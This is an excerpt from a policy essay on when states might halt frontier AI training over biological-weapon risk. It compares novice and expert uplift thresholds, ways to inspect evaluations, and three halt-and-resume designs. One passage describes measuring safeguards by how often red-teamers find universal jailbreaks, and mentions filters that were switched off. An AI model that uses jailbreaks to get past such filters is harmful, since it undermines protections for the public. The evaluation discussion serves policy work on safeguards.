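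AI has also helped specialists make new viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layered defences before the capability becomes undeniably advanced or someone demonstrates that it works. A late trigger would miss that chance, because the clearest proof that the threshold had been crossed would be an attack.

A halt at the novice threshold would also prevent the expert crossing for as long as it lasted. If the expert crossing would otherwise come two years later, the worked example's figures with safeguards imply that the earlier halt would prevent at most 50 expected deaths from novice attacks in those two years. If there were also a one in ten chance that evaluators would otherwise recognise the expert crossing a year late, avoiding that delay would prevent another 500 expected deaths. Most of the benefit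 of stopping early therefore comes from protection against late recognition of the expert crossing, and governments could get some of that protection at lower cost through better tests.

Governments may not be ready to use either trigger soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. An international agreement to halt training is a much bigger step, so a model could cross the expert threshold before one exists.

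### What outside inspectors could check

The novice threshold is better suited to inspection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a trial, much like that of Hong and colleagues, in which novices simulate an attack's core steps. Governments could recruit their own science graduates for such trials, use harmless stand-ins and publish the results for other governments to check.

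Righetti's figure for such a trial is a gain of 10 percentage points among science graduates over three months. Detecting a rise from 1% to 11% four times out of five would take about 90 people in each group, slightly more than Hong and colleagues had. The counts from their trial are compatible with a gain of up to about 7 points, so mid-2025 models would have stayed below a 10-point threshold even under the rule-out standard. The same data would have crossed a threshold set at a doubling. The comparison is loose because the two trials would differ in length and tasks, but it shows that the result can depend on whether states write their threshold as a ratio or an absolute gain.

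Righetti's test for help with novel viruses is much harder to share. Specialists would work with the model in a secure setting to produce a design, and a panel appointed by US national security officials would judge how dangerous it was. China would have no reason to trust that panel, and no government would want to hand the design to foreign inspectors. Inspectors could check that the panel had followed the agreed procedure, but not examine the evidence for its verdict.

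Harmless tests avoid that problem, but they measure danger less directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to connect their results to harm. For each task in a test, experts assume that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and they estimate each term of the risk model on that assumption. States could agree in advance on how to convert scores into risk estimates, so that they would argue about what a score means before any country's company was at risk of having to stop. The conversions would still be opinions, and the experts' record on novices suggests that they could be badly wrong.

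Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has warned that commitments triggered by test results rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track for that role. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues more narrowly that companies justify releases partly with tests showing that a model is still below some level, and that those tests are running out. It suggests unsolved problems as a possible replacement. Harmless unsolved design problems would suit the expert threshold particularly well, because it concerns work that no one has done before. They would be less useful for testing the novice threshold, because novices mostly need help with things specialists already know.

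### Three ways to combine the thresholds

States don't have to choose a single threshold and a single response.

| Design | Training stops when | Training resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at the novice threshold, halt at the expert threshold | A model crosses the expert threshold | Outside reviewers confirm that the developer can protect the weights from capable thieves and that its safeguards hold against expert teams |
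| Halt at the novice threshold only if safeguards fail | A model past the novice threshold fails an agreed safeguard test | The developer passes a repeat test by different testers, and an audit finds the filters running on every route to the model |
| Halt at an early-warning point | A model reaches an agreed score or trial result below the expert threshold | A fixed period ends, unless a longer expert trial can't rule out a crossing |

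**Safeguards, then a halt.** This design would require everyone to follow OpenAI's current arrangement, and it matches the responses to the harms in the worked example. Companies' present promises are weaker. In October 2026, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, criticises the accord for leaving companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

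The design's weakness is that the expert verdict could come late. But under the rule-out standard, the halt might begin as soon as the agreement took effect. States that chose this design would need to say openly whether they accepted that.

If failed safeguards trigger the halt, the developer controls how long it lasts, because the developer can end it by fixing them. The test also has a natural numerical measure, how often testers find a universal jailbreak. If they search for 3,000 hours and find none, they can be about 95% confident that their method finds one less than once per 1,000 hours on average.

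But such a test measures how strong the filters are when they are running. It would have missed the eleven months when Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, so the end condition needs an audit as well. The agreement would also have to require withdrawal of the model that failed.

Models with published weights are a more awkward case, because every one past the novice threshold would fail the test. China's government would probably see that as a rule against its own developers. Exempting these models would give attackers an easy substitute for the ones the agreement covers.

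**A halt at an early warning.** Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign to act. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unusual rise and advised waiting. The agreed sign prevented an expensive response to two isolated infections, and it would have forced a response to a real emergency.

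Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and lists three warning signs: a person without advanced expertise using AI to solve problems that used to need expert judgment, an order for a dangerous AI-generated design, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Each comes with a response, such as independent testing before release or wider screening by suppliers, but none is a halt. Two of the three signs concern beginners, so states would need to write their own for expert uplift.

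The main weakness is the harm a false alarm would cause. In the earlier illustration, an unnecessary six-month halt would cause 50,000 deaths by delaying treatments. In the worked example, recognising a safeguarded expert crossing a year late would cause 5,000. On those figures, an early halt makes sense only to someone who thinks the expert danger is at least ten times greater than the example assumes, or that a short halt would delay very little medicine. States could reduce the harm by stopping only the largest training run while evaluators finish a longer trial.

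The fixed period matters most in this design, because the halt begins on partial evidence. Six months would be enough to recruit for, run and analyse one trial on the scale of the novice study. If the model was clearly below the expert threshold in that trial, training would resume and evaluators would set the next warning point higher. Otherwise, the halt would continue until the developer met the security and safeguard conditions of the first design.

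These end conditions are all biological, but states may have other reasons to keep training stopped. Lifland thinks that making the overall risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, mainly because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent systems safe. A developer could secure its weights and pass every biological test within months. If the agreement named biology as its only reason for halting, its members would then have to let training resume or negotiate a new agreement.
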